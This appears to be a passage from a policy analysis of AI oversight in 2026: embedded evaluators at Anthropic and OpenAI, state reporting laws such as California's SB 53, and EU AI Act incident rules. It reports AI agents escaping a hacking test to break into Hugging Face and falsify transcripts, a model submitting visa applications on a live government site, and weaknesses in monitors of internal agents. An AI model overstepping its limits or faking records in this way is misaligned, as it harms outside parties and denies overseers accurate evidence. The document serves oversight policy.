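The best evidence that access helps comes from METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. One of them could have caused the system to miss a large share of the activity it was supposed to watch. METR thought it unlikely that anyone would have found it without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The trial was small, but it found the weaknesses before they had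 caused an incident.

"Embedded" can mean anything from a desk for a week to permanent access. Charnock and colleagues set out the main choices and recommend an option for each:

| Choice | Range of options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, staff, documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar risk work; the developer should give a reason for any refusal |
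| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous, with a targeted investigation after a serious incident |
| Publication | Nothing, a notice that the work took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months, with narrow redaction rights |
| Escalation | None, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board; eventually a government body if the others fail to act |

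They want all three kinds of access so that each can be checked against the others. A document may describe a monitoring system that staff no longer use, and an engineer may not know that a setting changed recently. Continuous access would also let evaluators notice when a company retrains a model or gives it new tools.

Escalation gets less attention than access, but it determines whether anyone acts on a finding. Suppose an evaluator discovers in the second week of a training run that the monitors are missing half of what they should catch. If the finding goes into a quarterly report, the run might be over before the public learns of it. A named executive or a board, if told immediately, could choose to pause the run that day. Charnock and colleagues don't propose giving evaluators the power to pause a run, so under their recommendations the decision stays with the company unless a government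 steps in.

Developers reasonably object that evaluators might overhear trade secrets or take them to a rival. Other industries have faced the same problem. Banks, for example, host inspectors in locked rooms, and some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. If evaluators used company laptops and observed similar waiting periods, they might be less likely to leak secrets than ordinary employees, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

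The legal risk is harder to remove. Evaluators' notes could become evidence in a lawsuit. A federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues point out that only companies that agree to voluntary assessments take on this risk. They suggest agreed procedures for redaction and court orders, but these would only reduce the risk. Requiring assessments of every frontier developer would do more to remove the advantage of refusing.

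### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September

The incident at Hugging Face made embedded evaluation a public issue. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access." Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

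None of these pledges settled how much access an evaluator would get. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published at the end of the month, warned that the promise might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. It proposed that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to try to verify or disprove.

#### Anthropic's programme

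Anthropic was first to announce results. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) says that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. Six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's published conclusions but can require METR to redact some sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

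Three weeks later, METR published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It had worked on the study for 11 weeks between August and October, starting before Amodei's pledge. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR used performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

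The estimate is uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the tests, the pace had risen by a factor of between 1.1, which would be almost no change, and 2.9, which would be alarming. Including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident, however, that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. To reach that conclusion, it needed internal compute figures that outsiders can't normally see.

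Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason because the assessment was about how to speed up AI research. METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This gave the public a better idea of what was missing than the Frontier Risk Report had, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on a question about which METR was very uncertain.

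#### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced its programme on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four outside groups, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research would send six people for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. A second assessment would test OpenAI's monitors.
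- Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour, would spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception, as it explained in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

Three of the four projects could produce evidence that nobody outside OpenAI has had before. The fourth, Goodfire's, will produce findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it looked a lot like contract work. He welcomed the programme as a whole but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. He also noted that OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and had not mentioned the September pledge.

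Critics focused on the evaluators' access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee not on an approved list contacted Apollo, the evaluators would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage employees from reporting concerns about the company. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

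According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms protect Apollo's editorial freedom better than the Frontier Risk Report's terms protected METR's, even though Apollo's access is narrow.

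Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. By December 4, with the four-month pilot barely begun, Apollo had used that right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's either. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching any definite conclusion about whether OpenAI's models would work against their users.

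## Reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access voluntarily, so they could also limit what the evaluators saw. Three US states have passed laws requiring some records. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. All three rely mostly on developers' own accounts, and only the Illinois law requires an outside party to check them.

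### What California puts on file

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the proposed federal rule of 2024, it explicitly counts fine-tuning and other later training toward that total. A model whose main run and post-training together used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would therefore be covered. The law applies as soon as a developer starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

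Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

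The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from internal use. The company chooses what to promise on each topic, but it must keep those promises, review the framework every year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, but not for a model that only their own staff use. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

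#### Incident reports

Any frontier developer, large or small, has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A report must give:

- the date
- the reasons the incident qualifies
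- a short, plain description
- whether the incident involved internal use of a model

The law does not require logs, transcripts or even the model's name. Members of the public can also file reports through the online portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. If someone else's AI agents broke into a company's systems, the company could therefore create its own record of the incident. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

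#### Whistleblower reports

SB 53 also bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who raised the concern every month, and report to directors every quarter.

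These special protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill removed contractors. The provisions presumably would not protect embedded evaluators either, since they work for outside groups.

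#### What the public will see

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. Officials may share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. The public gets much less information than these officials can. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of due dates, shows no report filed yet. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on whistleblowers.

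The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to file, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to follow its own framework. An earlier version allowed $10 million, according to the legislative analysis. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum to count as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

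### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

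The injury requirement makes the definition narrow. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 until someone was hurt. Similarly, if an agent copied itself to rented servers and ran there unnoticed for a month, the developer would not have to report the incident as a loss of control unless it caused an injury. The incident might qualify as deception if the agent had also falsified its logs.

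Deception is therefore the only kind of near miss that developers must report, and they have to judge whether it "materially" increased the risk of a catastrophe. A developer that decides an incident does not qualify does not have to tell the state or explain why.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify

The July break-in at Hugging Face was the first prominent test of this definition. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

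The wording of the law supports Snow on three of the four kinds of incident. No public account describes a death or injury, so neither weight theft nor loss of control would count. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is one of the dangers the law names, but nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion.

The case is less clear for deception. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, and SB 53 covers deception that subverts a developer's monitoring. The incident happened during a test, but the law exempts only tests designed to elicit such deception, and OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack. One could reasonably argue that agents willing to fake records while attacking a real company had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe, though others could answer that trying to get the answers to a test is far from killing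 50 people. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so the state has a decent reason to look at this part of the definition again.

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That limit is sensible for phishing emails and stolen laptops, but harder to defend when a developer's own models have escaped a test and attacked another company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

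#### How Wiener and OpenAI responded

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Wiener had some interest in this comparison because he wrote both bills and was running for Congress. Audits might have exposed weak containment before July, but annual audits could easily have missed a problem that arose between them.

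Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. The law does require an annual review of which models and developers it should cover, including whether outsiders could verify which ones are covered. But the review does not include the definition of an incident, so the legislature would have to fix that gap itself.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

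This wording would have covered the Hugging Face incident, and the word "could" would also cover some near misses. But the amendment focuses on harm to outsiders, so it would probably not require OpenAI to report agents that spent weeks evading its monitors without touching another company's systems.

It would also miss some unusual incidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the government processed none of them and that Anthropic reported the episode itself. An official responsible for AI safety would want to know about the incident even though nobody was hurt, the department said its systems were never compromised, and the model apparently did not set out to deceive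 anyone.

The White House then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. A federal process could affect reporting under SB 53, because Cal OES may let developers follow federal rules or guidance instead of the state's incident-reporting rules if the federal version is at least substantially equivalent. The federal version need not include reporting to California, so the state could gain a better reporting standard but stop receiving the reports itself.

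### What the internal-use summaries could contain

SB 53 also requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This requirement covers unreleased models, which the proposed federal rule largely overlooked. The bill originally required developers to publish these assessments, but late amendments replaced that duty with confidential summaries.

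The law does not specify what a summary must include. A company might comply with a paragraph saying that it had assessed the risk and found it low. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock and colleagues propose questions that would make the filings more useful, in four categories:

- Capabilities: how internal models relate to released ones, how they score on tests of AI research and software engineering, where they are much stronger than public models, and what share of the computing for running models goes to them.
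- Usage: which tasks they perform, such as coding or generating training data, and how much human supervision they get.
- Safety mitigations: what monitors and other controls the company uses, whether it has tried to make its models fool them, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour.
- Governance: which uses the company forbids, which behaviour it watches for, what it plans to do if it sees that behaviour, and how often it reviews its rules.

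These answers would be most useful if compared over time. Suppose a company reported in March that experts reviewed 60% of the changes to its training process and that agents usually worked alone for an hour. In September, it reported that experts reviewed 20% of the changes and that agents usually worked alone for two days. Together, the filings would show that people were supervising much less of the work, though neither would prove that anything was unsafe. An official could then ask whether the monitoring had improved enough to compensate. If the company had reported only that risk was "low" in both quarters, the official would not see the change.

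Charnock and colleagues concede that disclosure has drawbacks. Figures on computing could reveal a company's research strategy, including a new training run long before release. If the figures showed a big shift toward internal use, rivals might speed up their own automated research. Descriptions of how models are used could expose proprietary methods, and details of safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model evade them. Running the tests also takes computing power and care, and the most capable models may be close to the maximum score on some of them.

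Charnock and colleagues' main answer is for companies to publish only general summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Companies could also disclose some facts after a delay, express computing figures in relative terms, and report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Charnock and colleagues admit that this cannot remove every concern, because a regulator may dislike what an honest account describes. That objection should not defeat the proposal, since one reason to collect the summaries is to find practices that regulators would dislike.

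California's confidentiality rules already fit much of this approach. Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The bigger weakness is that SB 53 does not assign anyone to compare the summaries with logs or transcripts.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act largely copies SB 53. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. A New York incident report contains the same four items as a California one, and the public can file one too. Charnock and colleagues also count New York among the places that require private reports on internal use.

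The clearest difference is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York also exempts universities and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) explains. The chart lists whistleblower protections only for California.

New York has added a registration system. From January 1, 2027, the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and major owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% or did so in the past five years. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information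 changes materially, and the state publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

The register contains nothing about training runs, computing or test results, so it helps officials contact a company more than it helps them learn what the company is doing. It also funds those officials, because New York divides the cost of administering the law among the large developers. The 2023 federal scheme had no such funding. The new office, inside the Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

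In New York, failing to register or to correct false information costs $1,000 a day. Other violations can bring fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The insurance publisher IRMI notes that the Attorney General enforces the act and that private individuals cannot sue under it. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) adds that New York, like California, exempts incident reports from its public records law.

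Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits by an independent third party from 2028. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes this requirement and the accompanying rules on auditors' access, record retention and what gets published. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. Audits strengthen the comparison because investors also rely on outside accountants to check companies' disclosures.

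| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model has a link to New York; universities exempt | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Who checks | Cal OES reviews incident reports; no required audit | A state office oversees the law; no required audit | An independent auditor, every year |
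| What the public can read | Frameworks, transparency reports, an anonymised yearly summary of incidents | Frameworks, transparency reports, a list of registered developers | Frameworks, transparency reports, and audit results under the law's publication rules |

The effect of the Illinois audits will depend on the standard auditors apply. If they mainly check whether a company follows its own framework, a company that promised little could pass easily, while a more ambitious rival could fail. They would still catch a company that claimed to monitor all its agents but monitored only half.

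Two new California laws prepare for audits without requiring them. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme of state-recognised auditors. A court may consider a company's audit if someone sues over harm from its AI, but the audit does not settle the case. From 2029, AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and follow rules on their independence.

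### GovAI's proposed repairs

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), published on September 16, argues that California, New York and Illinois require companies to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence companies must keep. On September 18, the research organisation GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara with seven recommendations. It observes that the public had learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents had breached, not through the mandatory reporting systems.

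Kara recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. These changes would do the most to close the gap that Hugging Face exposed, but it is difficult to decide which near misses matter. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus even on what an AI "incident" was.

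A duty to report every event that could have caused harm might produce more reports than an agency could review. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and its monitors flag one in 10,000 as potentially harmful. The company would have 100 possible near misses a day, or 36,500 a year. A workable rule might require prompt reports only when an agent gets out of its permitted environment, reaches an outside system or disables a monitor. Companies could report the rest as quarterly totals.

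Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on what data developers must preserve. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only the unredacted versions of published documents, not transcripts, messages between agents or copies of the model. At OpenAI, the investigators had to rely on some falsified transcripts and could not query the main model. A rule requiring a protected copy of the logs and a usable copy of the model would have given them considerably more evidence.

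Another recommendation is to develop more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever ran it. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. If a victim cannot tell whose agent attacked it, it can still report the attack, but officials would not know which developer to question.

The most divisive recommendation is likely to be a trial of safe harbour arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. At present, a company that reports a borderline incident invites an investigation, lawsuits and bad publicity, while one that reads the definition narrowly and stays quiet may face no consequences. Safe harbour would make honest reporting less risky, but if it were too generous it could also protect reckless companies. A sensible version might reduce penalties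 for late or incomplete reporting while leaving victims free to sue over the harm itself. A pilot, as Kara suggests, would help show whether companies report more under such an arrangement.

Finally, Kara wants developers to plan how to fix the failures, regulators to confirm that developers have carried out those plans, and other companies to be told what was learned. SB 53 lets a developer amend a report when it learns more, but does not require it to show that it has fixed anything.

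### California's next steps

On September 18, the same day as GovAI's brief, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up the new audit laws and recommend further changes. The agencies' proposals came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

- have the state set baseline safety standards for AI companies
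- require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and release
- expand incident reporting
- require verified plans for containing and shutting down models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

State standards would give every auditor the same minimum to apply, which would fix the main weakness of audits based on a company's own framework. Testing during training would also produce evidence much earlier than SB 53's transparency reports, which a company can publish on the day of release.

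The cap on self-improvement would be the hardest of the proposals to enforce with the records California now collects. Officials would need to know how much of the work on a new model its predecessors did, and how much of that work people reviewed. Charnock and colleagues want companies to answer these questions, among others, but SB 53 does not require them to. A developer close to the limit would also have a reason to understate its models' contribution, so officials would need an outsider to check the figures.

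The Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues, published eight days before the recommendations, also called for fuller reporting of serious incidents and a stronger evaluation system. It treated SB 53 as a first step that would produce evidence for later policy. The Hugging Face case only partly supports that view, because the evidence that exposed the law's weaknesses came from OpenAI and the investigators it invited.

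Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act when he takes office in January and said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". The article quotes only supporters and draws on two releases from the governor's office, so it is a poor guide to how much opposition the plan will meet. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

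California may struggle to move as quickly as its leaders want. Moses explains that a bill usually takes effect the January after it passes, so one passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. An urgent bill could take effect sooner but would need a two-thirds vote. A federal task force set up to contest state AI laws might also challenge any binding safety standard in court.

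## Reporting duties in the European Union

The European Union already has some of the powers that California's agencies asked for in November. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, lets officials demand a developer's records, test its models and, as a last resort, take a model off the European market. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the incident became their first serious test.

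The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text). The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, supervises these companies through its AI Office.

### Which models carry systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities are advanced enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a tenth of the US threshold, and the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would pass it in less than three days. According to the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The Commission can also designate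 a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, for example because many businesses use it.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. In the earlier example, a company decided on April 20 to start a 29-day run, and the proposed US rule required no notice until July 15. If the company planned to release the model in Europe, the EU would expect notice by May 4, with 15 days of training left. The company may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject that argument.

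### What the Act requires

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on how they designed, trained and tested each model, including the computing power and energy they used. The AI Office can request this documentation at any time. If a model carries systemic risk, the provider must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it.

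Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires providers of these models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" any serious incident and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

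The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out the harms that make an incident "serious":

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is broader than California's in one respect, because property damage need only be "serious", whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than $1 billion. But like California's, it leaves out most near misses. DLA Piper says the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains some of them for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but explicitly excludes incidents involving general-purpose models.

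The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but left the duties on general-purpose models in place. The guide also says that new enforcement powers cover the providers of those models. The recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describe these powers as covering AI systems, including products that a company builds on its own model. The powers include on-site inspections. Officials could therefore probably inspect OpenAI's premises in a case about ChatGPT, but it is doubtful that they could in a case about an unreleased model.

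### The Code of Practice

The phrase "without undue delay" is vague, so most large developers rely on a more specific document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

#### The model report

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a model report for the AI Office before releasing a model with systemic risk. The report describes how the developer built and tested the model, why it considers the risks acceptable, and what could undermine that conclusion. The AI Office should receive the report by the day of release, but a developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first.

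The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This gives officials some raw evidence as well as the developer's summary, although five samples can easily miss a problem. If a model misbehaved in 5% of its answers, there would be about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none of the five samples showed it.

Developers also have to describe how they have used the model and how they expect people to use it, including any role in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. This is more specific than California's summaries of internal risk assessments, but the Code does not require figures such as the share of changes that people reviewed. Developers also need not provide the description until they release the model, as with the model registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed.

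#### Outside evaluators

The Code requires developers to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or if it started looking for evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

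The exception for similar models is sensible for minor updates, but the developer itself decides whether the models are similar enough. It has to justify that decision in its model report, so the AI Office can at least challenge it. If outside evaluators took part, the developer attaches any available reports from them. The Code does not require embedded evaluators, and an outside group could meet its requirements by testing the finished model through an ordinary connection.

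#### Incident deadlines and record retention

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the type of harm:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

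The time limit starts when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause and describe any related pattern the developer has noticed, including near misses. The AI Office can therefore learn about near misses, which don't need their own reports, as background to a serious incident.

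Under the Code, developers keep incident documentation for at least five years, and documentation on the model's design, tests and safeguards for ten years after release. But the Code does not clearly require them to keep a working copy of a model involved in an incident, and neither does California's much narrower retention rule.

#### Who signed, and what the others must do

The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had publicly refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

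Companies that do not sign the Code have the same duties under the Act, but must show the Commission that they meet them by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code and explain any gaps. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. Meta could send far less by default than OpenAI, so the AI Office may have the weakest evidence about the companies that chose to share least.

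### From a file to an order

The AI Office can follow up on a model report or an incident notice in stages:

1. It can formally request documents and information (Article 91). The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
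3. The Commission can require the company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
4. It can fine a company that breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or ignores a required measure (Article 101).

An evaluation under Article 92 would turn a company's self-report into a checked record, and Article 93 authorizes action on that record. But restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model affects its availability on the market. The Act provides no equally clear power to stop a developer from training a model or using it internally.

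A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for the first year.

It is uncertain whether the AI Office has enough staff for this work. Before its full powers took effect, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission has hired METR and other outside specialists to help regulators spot signs that a model might escape human oversight, The Irish Times (2026) reports. The Commission can also consult the 60 independent experts described in its *AI Scientific Panel*, who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The panel's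 members include Miles Brundage, whose assurance levels appear above, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. Their experience is useful, but Hobbhahn would have a conflict of interest in a case about OpenAI because of Apollo's pilot there.

#### The first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests in early September. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a report by the news outlet Euractiv, the Commission asked developers how they would stop people or other AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked what access outside evaluators received, what developers did about the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how developers monitored use after release.

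The question about recommendations is useful because outside evaluators cannot make a company fix what they find. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some providers had not received a request because officials had already been in close contact with them.

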